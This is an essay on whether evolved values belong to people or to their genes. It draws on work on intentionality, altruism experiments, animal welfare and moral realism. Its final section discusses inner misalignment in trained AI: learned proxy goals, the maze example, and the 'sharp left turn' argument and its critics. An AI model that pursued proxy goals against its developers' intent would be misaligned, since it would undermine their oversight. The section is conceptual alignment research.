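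Goetz's defender came close to saying this himself. He suggested calling values "exogenous" if they come from outside a system and "endogenous" if they come from inside it, and called this "a two-place word". Inclusive fitness, for example, is exogenous to people but endogenous to evolution. Likewise, we can't say whether a value is terminal without saying which system we mean.

Once we separate the two meanings, both sides' main claims can be true. Reproductive success was the criterion that shaped human wants, and people want many things for their own sake. One of Goetz's readers combined these claims early in the discussion. He wrote that nobody can directly observe reproductive fitness, so the brain must use proxies for it, and those proxies would then be human terminal values. Goetz replied that they are more like heuristics. But people use a heuristic to get at something else they care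 about, as when a cook checks a cake's colour to tell whether it's done. Someone who eats the cake because it's sweet isn't using the sweetness to estimate how many descendants she'll have.

Part of the remaining dispute is psychological. People's reasons for what they want may end in many final values, in one, or in nothing very definite, and Goetz's points about conflict and change are good evidence that the result is messy. Another part is philosophical: whether an evolved creature can have purposes of its own if its mind exists only because minds like it once served genes.

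### Whose purposes does a robot have?

*Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) approaches the philosophical question with a story. You want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to lie unconscious in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. The capsule needs power and protection for more than 400 years, and you can't count on your great-grandchildren to look after it. You could put it in a fixed building, but somebody might want to build a motorway there. So you build a giant robot, put the capsule inside it, and go to sleep.

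You can't steer the robot while you're asleep, so it has to find energy, recognise danger and make its own plans. Because other people have had the same idea, it must also compete or form alliances with their robots. It will develop goals you never thought of, and some of its projects may last a century. It may even harm you if another robot persuades it to give up its mission.

Many philosophers would say that the robot doesn't really have purposes, because whatever its internal states are about, they are about it only thanks to you. They call this derived intentionality. (Intentionality is the property of being about something. A shopping list is about milk only because somebody uses it to buy milk.) On this view, people have original intentionality, which they get from nobody. Dennett thinks that this leads to trouble:

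1. The robot's purposes derive from those of its designer.
2. If a purpose is derived, it isn't really the robot's own.
3. People are also products of a design process, and genes were its main beneficiaries.
4. Therefore people's purposes aren't really their own either.

Dennett accepts that human purposes are derived but rejects step 2. He argues that our thoughts really are about things, even though this capacity comes from natural selection, which represents nothing. Like Goetz, he ends the chain at selection. Hearts became common because they circulate blood, not because of the sound they make, so they exist for a reason even though nobody had that reason in mind.

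Dennett's robot example supports the critic more than Goetz. Dennett writes that our interests may diverge from those of our genes, and that we can learn to ignore the goal of preserving them and choose our own highest good. The robot's purposes can derive from its owner's and still be the ones it acts on. People are in a simpler position than the robot because genes, unlike the robot's owner, have no wishes to betray.

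Dennett's other example is a coin detector in an American drinks machine, which accepts quarters. It also accepts a very similar coin that Panama once minted. In the United States, accepting the Panamanian coin is a mistake. But if a drinks company in Panama chooses the same detector because it accepts the local coin, its job is now to detect that coin, and accepting a quarter is the mistake, even though nothing inside the detector has changed. By similar reasoning, sexual desire may have spread because it led to children, but a couple who now rely on it for closeness have given it another job.

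In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalls being dumbfounded when philosophers dismissed his suggestion that people are survival machines for their genes, since he considers the underlying biology uncontested. But a philosopher could accept the biology and still doubt Dennett's conclusion about meaning, because explaining where minds came from doesn't by itself settle what their thoughts are about.

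### Can selection produce purposes that oppose reproduction?

The philosopher Ruth Millikan ties purpose closely to selection. She defines a thing's proper function as, roughly, what its ancestors did that helps explain why it exists. Pumping blood, for example, is a proper function of the heart. Her definition also covers learned behaviour, customs, words and tools. In *On the Rumored Takeover by the Genes and the Memes*, Millikan (2021) asks how a person's purposes relate to those of their genes and of memes, such as tunes and fashions, which spread because people copy them.

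In a review of Millikan's book *Varieties of Meaning*, Trakakis explains that Millikan considers a reflex's purpose as real as an intention's. Most people would say that a reflex has a purpose only in a manner of speaking. Suppose a patient is about to get eye drops. She intends not to blink, but her reflex closes the eye, because its purpose is to keep things out. Millikan thinks both purposes come from some form of selection.

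This seems to support Goetz, but Millikan also argues that a conscious intention has a proper function that matches its content. The capacity to form intentions presumably spread because people who formed them often did what they intended, which was often useful. The function of an intention to buy bread is therefore to get the person to buy bread. By the same reasoning, the function of a woman's intention to avoid pregnancy is to help her avoid pregnancy, even though the capacity behind it spread by helping her ancestors leave descendants. So even if every purpose comes from selection, a person can have purposes that work against reproduction.

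*Purposes, Parts, and Persons* argues that Millikan goes too far in treating all purposes alike. It accepts that intentions and the brain mechanisms behind them may both have proper functions, but separates them using the distinction between proximate and ultimate explanation. A person's intentions are proximately purposeful, while the brain mechanisms are ultimately purposeful, so the intentions don't reduce to the mechanisms' biological functions. This distinction is close to the one between the two meanings of "terminal", and it is a useful correction for anyone who infers from Millikan's equal treatment of purposes that a reflex is one of the patient's reasons.

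Dennett and Millikan also disagree about how definite evolved purposes are. The taste for sweetness helped our ancestors find sugar, which gave them energy, which helped them leave descendants, and any of these could be called its purpose. Dennett holds that when several answers fit equally well, there is no further fact about which is right. Millikan (2021), in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, grants that what selection favoured a trait for is often vague, but argues that the vagueness is local and that most of nature's purposes are definite within fairly narrow limits.

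Goetz needs leaving descendants to be the one true purpose and everything before it only a step, and neither view quite supports that. If Dennett is right, there may be no one true purpose. On Millikan's view, the purpose of a taste may well be something more specific, such as finding sugar, because almost every organ helps its owner leave descendants.

### Would selection produce parents who really care?

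Even if people have purposes of their own, those purposes might all serve a single one. According to psychological hedonism, people ultimately want only their own pleasure and the absence of pain. On this view, Maya helps her brother because she enjoys seeing him happy, or because she would feel bad if she didn't help.

Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson examine this view in *Unto Others* (1998). They distinguish evolutionary altruism from psychological altruism, in which someone wants another's good for its own sake. Evolutionary altruism, like the worker bee's, requires no motive.

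Sober had argued that selection could favour real care. He and Wilson developed this into an argument against hedonism by comparing two ways in which a mother might come to rescue her child:

1. A hedonist mother notices that the child is in danger, feels distress or expects to feel it, believes that a rescue will make her feel better, and acts.
2. A mother who also wants the child to be safe for its own sake can act as soon as she notices the danger, even if one of the other steps fails.
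3. Two ways of reaching the same result are more reliable than one.
4. A brain that can produce the first kind of mother could also produce the second, at little extra cost.
5. Selection therefore probably favoured parents who want their children's safety for its own sake, as well as wanting pleasure.

Suppose that once a mother has noticed the danger, each motive alone would lead her to act 90 per cent of the time, and that the two motives fail independently. A hedonist mother then fails to act in 10 per cent of emergencies, while a mother with both motives fails in 1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1).

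The size of this advantage depends on the two motives failing independently. If exhaustion weakens both at once, having two helps much less. Selection could also have made the hedonist mother more reliable by making her distress harder to ignore. The philosopher Stephen Stich added that Sober and Wilson treat the belief that helping will bring relief as an ordinary belief, which the mother might lose, when it could instead be innate and impossible for experience to change. The argument therefore makes real care plausible but can't establish it without evidence about how people's motives work.

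### What happened when people could walk away?

Hedonism is hard to test because people who help usually feel better afterwards, which we'd expect whether or not they helped *in order to* feel better. Global Dashboard's *The benefits and costs of altruism* (2011) describes how the social psychologist Daniel Batson spent 30 years testing the alternative, which he calls the empathy-altruism hypothesis. He holds that when we feel empathy for someone in need, we want to help for that person's sake.

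In his best-known experiment, published with colleagues in 1981, 44 women watched a student called Elaine appear to receive electric shocks during a memory task. They believed the shocks were real and happening live, but they were watching a recording of her acting. Elaine looked upset and explained that she had once fallen onto an electric fence as a child. The experimenter then asked each participant whether she would take Elaine's place.

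Batson's team had some women read that Elaine's interests and values were much like their own, which usually increases empathy, and had others read that Elaine's were very different. The team also varied whether women who didn't help had to watch all ten rounds of shocks or could leave after two. If the women helped only to end their own distress, those who could leave should have helped less, however much empathy they felt.

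| Share who offered to take the shocks | Could leave early | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different (less empathy) | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed similar (more empathy) | 91% | 82% |

Most of the women who felt less empathy left when they could, as a hedonist would expect. Only 2 of those 11 stayed and offered to help, compared with 10 of the 11 who felt more empathy. With groups this small, the percentages are very rough, but the difference is too large to put down to luck.

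The hedonist can reply that leaving the room doesn't end every unpleasant feeling, and psychologists have tested several versions of this reply. One version is that the women expected to feel guilty if they didn't help. In later studies, Batson gave people an excuse not to help by telling them that most others had refused, and those who felt a lot of empathy mostly helped anyway. Another is that the women wanted the satisfaction of having helped. But people who felt empathy were about as pleased when the victim escaped the shocks without their help as when they had rescued her themselves. A third is that the women expected to keep thinking about the victim if they didn't help. Eric Stocks and colleagues (2009) told some participants that a memory technique would soon make them forget about a student in need, and those who felt empathy still tended to help her.

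The results are mixed. Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1987) suggested that empathy makes people sad and that they help to cheer themselves up. They gave participants a harmless drink and told them it would keep their mood from changing for the next half hour, so participants believed that helping couldn't improve it. People who felt empathy helped less. Batson's team responded with a study in which participants expected something else to cheer them up soon, and those who felt empathy still helped just as much.

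Together, these experiments make it hard to believe that all helping aims at some later feeling. A hedonist can always suggest another feeling, but each new suggestion makes the theory look more ad hoc. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Moral Psychology Handbook*, in which Stich and colleagues assess this research, points out that egoism is an extremely bold claim about *all* motives. Its opponents need only say that some motives are self-interested and others aren't. If Stich and colleagues are right, the reviewer adds, there is no serious evidence for egoism at present, and every test so far is consistent with its being false. This leaves hedonists with most of the burden of proof, though it doesn't prove that altruism exists.

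### Deciding by pleasure and deciding for pleasure

Batson's experiments leave one version of hedonism untested. They change what people expect to feel *later*, for example by letting them leave or promising that they'll forget. But perhaps people choose whichever option feels most pleasant *now*, while they're thinking about it.

This version can also explain how people respond to a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick. He imagined a machine that would give you a lifetime of wonderful experiences while you floated in a tank. Many people say they would refuse, which suggests that they want more than pleasant experiences. Sober and Wilson point out that a hedonist can reply that people refuse because they find the thought of plugging in so unpleasant.

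In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers (2025) describes how this might work in the brain. When we consider doing something, we imagine the result, and the brain's valuation networks respond with some degree of pleasure or displeasure, which becomes part of what we imagine. On his account, to desire something is to have a mental representation of it that includes pleasure.

Many philosophers explain pleasure in terms of desire, as an experience that we want to have or to continue. Carruthers objects that people take pleasure in finishing an onerous task, such as a tax return, without wanting to continue it or do another.

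Berridge's rats are hard for this account to explain, because electrical stimulation made them eat eagerly without showing more signs of "liking" the food. Carruthers allows that desires include an automatic urge to act, separate from the pleasure that enters into decisions, so he could say the stimulation increased only the urge. The rats that suddenly approached the salt lever fit his theory better. They had no pleasant memory of the salt, but their valuation networks may have begun to respond differently to the thought of it.

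According to Akademika's *Human Motives*, a summary of Carruthers's book on the subject, even if every option attracts us through pleasure, whether hedonism is true depends on what pleasure is. If pleasure is simply a good quality that some experiences have, hedonism follows, and a woman who takes Elaine's place does so for the pleasant feeling that comes with the thought of Elaine's relief. But Carruthers argues that pleasure represents its *object* as good, much as sight represents a tree as green. On this view, Elaine's relief itself attracts the woman, and the pleasure is how her brain registers the value of that relief. He concludes that people have several kinds of ultimate motive, including real altruism and a sense of duty.

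I find prices a useful analogy, since a shopper can use them to compare bread and apples without wanting the prices themselves.

The same holds for Cabanac's common scale. People may compare warmth, food and company by how pleasant they are and still want the things themselves.

The man who told Goetz that he wanted grandchildren because they would make him happy may want more than pleasure. When another reader suggested that people sometimes try to have children even when this makes their lives less enjoyable, he replied that by happiness he meant engagement, meaning and enjoyment together, and that children might well be worth having for the first two.

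Carruthers thinks pleasure represents adaptive value, which may seem to support Goetz. On this account, a desire can be correct or incorrect, much as a belief can. If someone has already eaten too much and still enjoys a fourth sweet snack, her pleasure misrepresents what the snack will do for her. But Carruthers adds that pleasure doesn't represent adaptive value *as such*. She experiences it only as a feeling that can be stronger or weaker, and nothing in it refers to descendants. Pleasure can therefore guide her by representing adaptive value without adaptive value being what she wants.

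## If genes' goals and felt preferences conflict, which should count?

People can value things for their own sake even if those values exist only because they once helped to spread genes. That doesn't settle which should count when people's values conflict with spreading their genes, as they do when a couple uses contraception. Animal welfare scientists face a practical version of this question when they judge whether a hen or a pig is doing well, because what natural selection shaped an animal to do isn't always what feels good to it.

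### Two ways to judge an animal's welfare

*Welfare by Design* (Barnard and Hurst, 1996) argues that we can interpret welfare only in terms of what natural selection designed an organism to do, and how its circumstances affect that design. The design needn't favour a long or comfortable life. An organism wears out its body reproducing, and how well it looks after itself depends on whether surviving will bring it more offspring later. Barnard and Hurst think our usual ideas of stress and coping are anthropomorphic, because we belong to a long-lived species that puts a lot of effort into staying alive.

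Ian Duncan, who studied farm animals at the University of Guelph, took the opposite view. *Should animal welfare be defined in terms of consciousness* quotes his 1993 statement that health, lack of stress and fitness are neither necessary nor sufficient for good welfare, because welfare "is dependent on what animals feel". In a book review, he calls sentience (the capacity to feel) the essential component of welfare.

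The two standards usually agree. For example, a broken leg hurts a sheep and stops it from walking. But *A scientific conception of animal welfare that reflects ethical concerns* describes cases where they don't. A calf that gets all the milk it needs from a bucket still wants to suck, and a pig may breathe air that damages its lungs without minding. *Understanding the multiple conceptions of animal welfare* adds that an infection can be too mild to make an animal feel ill.

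A more extreme case is the male antechinus, a small, insect-eating Australian marsupial that dies after its only breeding season. According to The Conversation's *Doing it to death*, rising stress hormones cause the males' immune systems to collapse, and they die with infections and internal bleeding. Zaid, Rainsford and colleagues (2024) found that male dusky antechinuses, but not females, also sleep less during the three-week season, and one male cut his sleep by more than half. In *The evolution of suicidal reproduction in mammals*, Fisher, Jones and colleagues (2015) compared Australian and South American species and concluded that the deaths are better explained by sexual selection, in which males compete more successfully for mates if they put all their energy into mating, than by the common idea that males sacrifice themselves to leave more food for the young.

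Suppose a keeper can give one of these males an implant that blocks the hormones, so that he sleeps normally and lives another year but never mates. By Barnard and Hurst's standard, the implant harms him, because it stops him from doing what selection designed him to do. By Duncan's standard, whether it harms him depends on how he would feel with and without it. If the infections and bleeding hurt, the implant spares him a lot of pain. If he is too excited to notice them, and a quiet year in a cage would bore him, the implant may be bad for him. Nobody knows what those three weeks feel like, which matters by Duncan's standard but not by Barnard and Hurst's.

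Barnard and Hurst think that animal suffering evolved as a general alarm for circumstances that an animal has no specific mechanism to deal with, and that feelings are too private to measure directly. They would instead study the rules by which an animal makes decisions, and give it the benefit of the doubt when its circumstances disrupt what those rules evolved to achieve. In India Environment Portal's *Biology of suffering*, the vet Carolina Manser objects that the two biologists have no evidence that a mouse fleeing a cat isn't suffering. Mice have very good mechanisms for escaping from cats, and fear is probably one of them, so a danger can be familiar to a species and still be horrible for the animal. Barnard and Hurst's method may well help us detect suffering, which is a reason to use it as evidence of what animals feel, not as a substitute for those feelings.

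We can also test a pure fitness standard by comparing two lives that feel the same but differ in fitness. Suppose two male antechinuses have the same experiences, but one mates with fertile females and the other with sterile ones. Only the first leaves descendants, and neither ever learns whether he has any. It is hard to see how the first one's life was better for him.

Farmers face this conflict with the parents of meat chickens. *Breeding for better welfare* reports that restricting the birds' food improves their health and reproductive potential but leaves them with signs of chronic hunger, and that the restriction has had to become more severe as breeders have produced faster-growing chickens. If we judged only by reproduction, we would call the restriction good for the hens. Barnard and Hurst could disagree, since a hen's appetite is part of her evolved design and the restriction frustrates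 it. So even people who judge welfare by function have to choose between what an animal evolved to do and what helps it reproduce now.

### Can something have interests without feelings?

Sentientism is the view that only beings with feelings have interests. The biologist Marian Dawkins writes in *Animal welfare and the paradox of animal consciousness* that people consider animal welfare fundamentally different from plant "welfare" because they believe that animals have feelings. Biocentrists hold that every living thing has interests. They mean that some things are good or bad for an oak, not that the oak *takes* an interest in anything.

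The philosopher Gary Varner bases biological interests on functions that evolved by natural selection. He gives the example of sailors who needed vitamin C before anyone knew it existed. Vitamin C was good for them, though they couldn't have wanted it. But they did want their gums to stop bleeding, so a sentientist can say that vitamin C was good for them because it served that want. Varner therefore needs a case in which nobody has a relevant want, such as that of a tree.

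Moosavi, in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, examines the reasoning behind biological interests. Applied to an oak, it runs:

1. Oaks have roots because roots that absorbed water helped earlier oaks survive and reproduce.
2. Absorbing water is therefore what the roots are for, and the oak has ends such as growth and survival.
3. Whatever helps a thing achieve its ends is good for it.
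4. Water is therefore good for the oak, even if nobody cares about the oak.

But people also choose the parts of a corkscrew for what they do, so by this reasoning it is good for a corkscrew to stay sharp. Varner tries to exclude corkscrews by counting only natural selection. John Basl and Ronald Sandler reply that biologists can now design living organisms, and that it would be odd if a bacterium had no interests just because somebody had engineered it. Natural selection may also act on nonliving things, because clay crystals can copy themselves with variations.

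According to Dunnington's review of *The Death of the Ethic of Life*, Basl thinks that plants and corkscrews both have a welfare, but that having a welfare doesn't give something moral status. Basl imagines the last woman on Earth destroying her remaining possessions before she dies, and thinks that she does nothing wrong. Moosavi points out that she would also do nothing wrong if her possessions had no interests.

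Moosavi objects to inferring what is good for a thing from its history. She borrows an example from the philosopher Mark Bedau, in which a stick floating down a river gets pinned against a rock by the backwash it creates. The stick stays there because it causes the backwash, but staying there isn't good for it. We also need to ask who benefits when something achieves its end, since a heart pumps blood for the sake of the whole animal, not for its own sake. Moosavi prefers to treat "function" as evaluative from the start, though she accepts that this limits the argument. It probably won't persuade anyone who doubts that an oak can benefit from anything.

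If biological interests exist, genes might have them too. Basl defines an organism's ends by selection among individual organisms, so his definition doesn't automatically cover genes. But selection also acts on genes within a body. If a history of selection is enough for an interest, the segregation distorter in fruit flies has an interest in ruining sperm that carry its rivals. The two copies of a growth gene in a fetus could have opposite interests in how much food the fetus gets. On Basl's view, we would owe these genes no more than we owe a simple tool, such as a corkscrew.

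People would also have biological interests that they don't feel. A woman who doesn't want children would have an interest in having some, and contraception would frustrate it. Most biocentrists would presumably put her wishes first. Varner thinks that the death of a creature with desires is generally worse than the death of one without. But if the unfelt interest never changes what anyone should do to or for her, we have little reason to believe it exists.

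### Siding with the robot

In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), the psychologist Keith Stanovich argued that people are robots who can discover this about themselves and put their own goals ahead of their genes' goals. The robot image comes from Richard Dawkins, who described people as "robot vehicles blindly programmed to preserve the selfish molecules known as genes" (quoted in Metanexus' *Selfish Genes and Inclusive Values*).

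Stanovich distinguishes fast, automatic mental processes from slower, analytic thinking. An automatic process responds in a fixed way to a particular trigger, while analytic thinking can pursue a general goal, such as staying healthy, in different ways depending on the situation. Most of our automatic responses benefit both us and our genes, as when we pull a hand out of a fire. But some can benefit our genes while harming us. For example, a married man who is strongly attracted to his best friend's wife might have another child if they had an affair, but he could lose his marriage and his friend. Stanovich would advise him to put the life he wants ahead of the attraction.

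Many of the desires that people have good reason to resist no longer serve their genes either. A fourth sweet snack, for example, can lower a person's reproductive fitness as well as harm her health, so turning it down need not conflict with her genes' goals.

Stanovich also doesn't think people should simply follow their strongest feelings. People can want things they don't like, and a smoker may wish he didn't want cigarettes. He doesn't trust every goal that comes from culture either. Ideas can spread because they are good at spreading, whether or not they help the people who hold them. Stanovich suggests avoiding ideas that harm us physically, false beliefs, and desires that would keep us from taking up other goals later. He is especially wary of ideas that discourage people from questioning them, such as a faith that treats doubt as a sin.

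Careful reflection can go wrong too. Stanovich discusses Huckleberry Finn, who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery though he has learned to believe it is wrong. Huck's sympathy for Jim is better than the principle he would use to correct it.

People who rebel against their genes may be using one motive that genes and culture gave them to overrule another. Suppose Ruth gives up on a promotion because chasing it leaves her no time for her friends. Her affection for her friends depends on evolved feelings as much as her ambition does, and her parents taught her that friends matter.

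Stanovich answers with the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors repairing their ship at sea, who can replace any plank, but only while standing on others. This is a good answer, although "rebellion" then seems too grand a word, since no part of Ruth is independent of her evolution and upbringing. If having evolved were enough to discredit a want, it would discredit all of Ruth's wants, including any wish to serve her genes. She needs a more specific objection to her ambition, and she has one, because it is making her give up something she cares about more.

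### Did selection lead us to moral truths?

Neurath's sailors only need a ship that floats. The repairs are less reassuring if the ship also has to reach a particular place, as it does for moral realists. They believe that some things are good or bad, right or wrong, independently of what anyone values, even after reflection. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that this is hard to combine with evolution:

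1. Natural selection has had a huge influence on what people value.
2. Realists must say either that this influence had nothing to do with the independent moral truths, or that it led us towards them.
3. If it had nothing to do with them, our values are probably mostly wrong, unless we have been very lucky.
4. If it led us towards them, our ancestors must have had more descendants because they could recognise moral truths. But there is a better scientific explanation of what we value.
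5. We should therefore give up realism, unless we are prepared to believe that most of our values are mistaken.

As evidence for the first step, Street points out that people nearly everywhere think they have reasons to stay alive, to favour their own children and to return favours. Chimpanzees seem to have simpler versions of these attitudes. She claims only that we would judge differently if our basic feelings had been different, not that genes determine our considered judgements. If people had evolved more like lions, men might often feel they should kill other men's children, and the children's mothers might not resent it.

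Street compares relying on selection to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer. A small calculation shows how lucky we would have to be. Suppose that ten moral questions have yes-or-no answers, and that selection settled each one as if by tossing a coin. The chance of getting at least eight right is

(45 + 10 + 1) ÷ 1,024 ≈ 5.5 per cent.

Real moral questions are connected, so one lucky guess could settle several of them. But they also have far more than two possible answers.

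Street's better explanation is that our values link circumstances to useful responses. Just as a reflex pulls your hand off a hot stove, a feeling that you should repay a favour gets you to repay it. Parents who thought they should look after their children left more descendants because the thought led them to do so, whether or not it was true. This explanation doesn't need independent moral truths, and it covers attitudes we now reject, such as the tendency to treat outsiders worse. It would be strange to say we have that tendency because our ancestors recognised that outsiders matter less.

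One realist reply is that people can use reason to correct the values selection gave them. Street answers that we can only assess some values by relying on others, which selection also shaped and which are therefore suspect too. Ruth faced the same difficulty, but it was less serious because she only wanted to find out what she cared about most. Her other wants are good evidence about that, even if they would be poor evidence about a truth that didn't depend on what she wanted.

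Perhaps our ability to recognise moral truths is a by-product of general intelligence. People are quite good at astrophysics, even though selection didn't favour it. Street thinks an ability as specialised as recognising moral truths is very unlikely to be an accident. The comparison with astrophysics also helps realists less than it seems to, because astronomers can discover they were wrong when a planet isn't where they predicted, and it is much harder to find an equivalent check on a moral belief.

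Others defend the claim that selection did lead us towards moral truths. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to it are flawed. The claim becomes more plausible if moral facts are natural facts. If wrongness is the same thing as, for example, causing needless suffering, then our ancestors could notice it as easily as they noticed a fire. Street replies that we would still have to rely on our evolved values to know that wrongness is needless suffering and not disloyalty to the tribe.

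The philosopher David Enoch tried to explain why our attitudes match moral truths without supposing that anyone perceived those truths. He assumed that survival is usually good. If it is, then selection pushed our ancestors' attitudes towards the truth by favouring those that helped them survive. This removes the coincidence, but it relies on one of the judgements that Street's argument calls into question. Enoch can fairly answer that we can't defend our eyesight without relying on it either. But with eyesight, we can explain why seeing a real cliff helped an animal.

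Another reply is that Street's argument proves too much, because it would also undermine realism about reasons for *belief*. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) presents this common objection, which holds that it is crazy to think that what we have reason to believe depends on our attitudes. Street says in a note that she thinks her dilemma can be extended in this way. This is uncomfortable for her, since her argument gives us reasons to believe something about evolution, and she presumably doesn't want those reasons to apply only to people with the right attitudes.

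Realists would most like evidence for their moral beliefs that doesn't rely on other moral beliefs, and none of these replies provides it. But the replies do show that the argument isn't a simple refutation. How much the argument troubles someone will depend on whether she thinks a whole area of belief needs that kind of outside support.

### Does this undermine a headache?

Realists often appeal to pain, which seems to be bad whatever anyone thinks about it. Street asks whether a sensation could be pain if the person having it didn't mind it. After certain drugs or operations, some patients report that they have the same sensation as before but it no longer bothers them. If that sensation still counts as pain, it is hard to see why the patient has a reason to get rid of it. If instead pain has to bother the person who has it, it is bad at least partly because of her own attitude. Street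 takes this as a point against realism, but a realist could accept it and say that pain is bad because of how it feels to us, not because we judge it to be bad.

Either way, the headache still matters to the woman who has it, because it bothers her and she wants it to stop. Learning why headaches evolved doesn't make that false. She also has a reason to take an aspirin. On the kind of view Street prefers, people's reasons depend on what they would value after thinking everything through, so evolution can explain where this reason came from without undermining it.

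The claim that her headache gives *other people* a reason to help, whatever they value, is much more vulnerable to Street's argument, and so is the same claim about a hen's hunger. If Street is right, we can't tell a farmer that the hen's hunger matters independently of all human attitudes. But we can ask him why he feels sorry for a hungry dog and not for the hen, and he may have no good answer.

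The argument doesn't show that genes' goals should count either. Someone who thinks we should have children because we evolved to reproduce is also making a value judgement, which doesn't follow from the biology. On a view like Street's, a man who wanted above all to spread his genes, and still wanted this after careful reflection, would have a reason to do so. But his reason would depend on what he wanted, so his sister, who wants to sail round the world, wouldn't share it.

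## What does the human case show about trained AI systems?

Ruth can decide which ambitions to give up without listing everything she values, but someone who wants to give human values to a machine may need such a list. Goetz wrote about genes because he doubted that anyone could make one. He had in mind plans like Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that a very capable AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. He objected that tracing values back to terminal ones would leave only statements about genes.

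### Can anyone write the list?

Goetz also argued in *Uncategories and empty categories* that felt values don't make sense apart from the human body. A list of people's simplest likes would include sweet and salty tastes, and an AI that enforced the list would have to preserve the standard human body for as long as the universe lasts. His critic saw nothing shameful in liking sweet tastes, and suggested that people could design new bodies that suit their values better than their evolved bodies do. But somebody would then have to decide which changes preserve what we care about, and they couldn't work that out from a list of tastes.

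Goetz joked that the Catholic Church had already looked for a small, consistent set of terminal values behind the values people express. He thought its rules on birth control and abortion served the goals of our genes. The Church's celibate priests don't fit that account, but the joke is a fair warning that many people may not recognise their own values in a consistent list.

The reader who defended Goetz asked the critic to imagine a twin raised among the Comanche, whom he described as legendary raiders. The defender expected the twins to disagree about what belongs on the list, although they were born with the same capacity to acquire values. The critic expected them to differ mainly about how to live, and thought their values would turn out to be very close once they had explained themselves to each other.

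A reply in the thread, apparently by Goetz, says that a "reflective equilibrium" method would answer the objection if it found a consistent set of human values without going back to terminal ones. Philosophers use this term for the state people reach when they have adjusted their principles and particular judgements until the two fit. Such a method could start from people's actual judgements, so it wouldn't need genes. It would still have to account for twins who reflect carefully and reach different conclusions.

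Heylighen suggests doing without a list of human values. Even someone choosing a product may care about two dozen things, such as price, safety and beauty, without giving them fixed weights, and people aren't aware of most of the values they use. But language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and he thinks they absorb human values along with human knowledge.

If he's right, nobody has to write the values down. But a system can represent a value without holding it, just as the geneticist who avoided the sperm bank could calculate how many descendants he was likely to have without wanting them. So we also need to know which goals training leads a system to pursue.

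### The argument from evolution

The behaviour of a neural network depends on a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a computer measures how well the network does, works out which small changes to the weights would improve the score, and makes them. The standard method is called gradient descent. Nobody writes the network's aims into it directly, so some researchers have looked to evolution for a precedent:

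1. Natural selection favoured brains according to their effect on inclusive fitness.
2. The resulting brains wanted food, sex, company and so on, which used to go with fitness.
3. When people became able to get these things without having more descendants, they did, and understanding evolution didn't change their minds.
4. Training favours networks according to a score.
5. A trained network may therefore come to pursue things that merely went with a high score in training, and keep pursuing them when they no longer do.

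Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave this idea much of its technical vocabulary in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They asked what happens when training produces a network that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. In one example, a system is rewarded for reaching the door in each maze, and every door in the training mazes is red. The system could learn to look for doors or for red things. Both aims earn the same reward in training, so the reward doesn't make the system more likely to learn the intended one. The difference would appear only in a different kind of maze, such as one with a blue door and a red window.

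Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI, used the human case more boldly, arguing in 2022 that when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas, its good behaviour may not extend with them. He called this the "sharp left turn". *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength*, a post that criticises the argument, quotes his version of the human case. In it, our ancestors ate and had sex without thinking about fitness, and when their descendants became able to reason about it, "they invent condoms".

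In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares tests step 3 with hypothetical offers. One would replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a calculation that did more for your fitness, without making you less attractive to partners. Another would let your children live on in computers, without any DNA. Someone who cared only about fitness would accept the first offer and be horrified by the second. Soares expects most people to refuse the first, and to go on loving their children after the second.

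Soares also separates the claim that people don't maximise fitness, which he hopes is uncontroversial, from the stronger claim that the future would not be very good if an AI cared about goodness only in the way that people care about fitness. People do love children, which is close to what selection favoured, but he thinks that small differences between aims grow when a powerful agent pursues them to extremes. The offers support the first claim well. The second needs further assumptions about how powerful the AI would be and how single-mindedly it would act.

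Yudkowsky and Soares brought the argument to a wider audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which has a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". By then, other researchers had been criticizing the comparison for several years.

### Two kinds of learning

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023), who had worked with Turner on how genes shape values, thinks the comparison confuses two processes. He points out that selection acts on genomes. A genome builds a brain, which then learns for decades from its own rewards and mistakes. When the person dies, everything the brain learned is lost except what other people have picked up. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts the network that produces the behavior.

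Ancestral and modern humans are therefore different "training runs", in Pope's terms, rather than one system that was trained on the savannah and then released into a city. A woman in Madrid learned to love ice cream by eating it, which her ancestor never had the chance to do. This resembles training a new network on new data, which nobody expects to give the same result as training on the old data.

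Pope is right about wants that people learn. But the woman learned to love ice cream because she already found sugar and fat rewarding, and selection had fixed those rewards long before ice cream existed. Those rewards still act in the new environment. They are more like a reward that an engineer wrote for one setting and left in place for another than like a trained network that misbehaves in a new setting. The box-world experiments showed that a reward that differs from the designer's goal can even be the best choice for a limited learner, as long as the setting stays similar.

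Pope uses the same distinction to explain why human abilities grew so suddenly. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second for 20 years, it makes about

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion

of them in the time selection takes for one step. For most animals, nearly all of that learning is lost at death. If human culture saves even one part in 10,000, each generation passes on the equivalent of more than 100,000 adjustments. The figures are rough, but they make it plausible that culture, and not some sudden change in the brain, produced the jump.

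Pope says that to repeat the human case for the same reasons, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose rewards had nothing to do with human aims, let it do about a billion times as much learning as the process that built it, and leave it unsupervised. He compares this to a car company using landmines as hubcaps, whose exploding cars would give other carmakers no reason to worry about their own hubcaps.

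Some AI systems have since moved a little closer to his conditions. A model may now reason for many pages before it answers, while its developers score only the answer. This reasoning is a long inner process with little supervision, but it still uses weights that training adjusted directly, and it falls far short of a factor of a billion.

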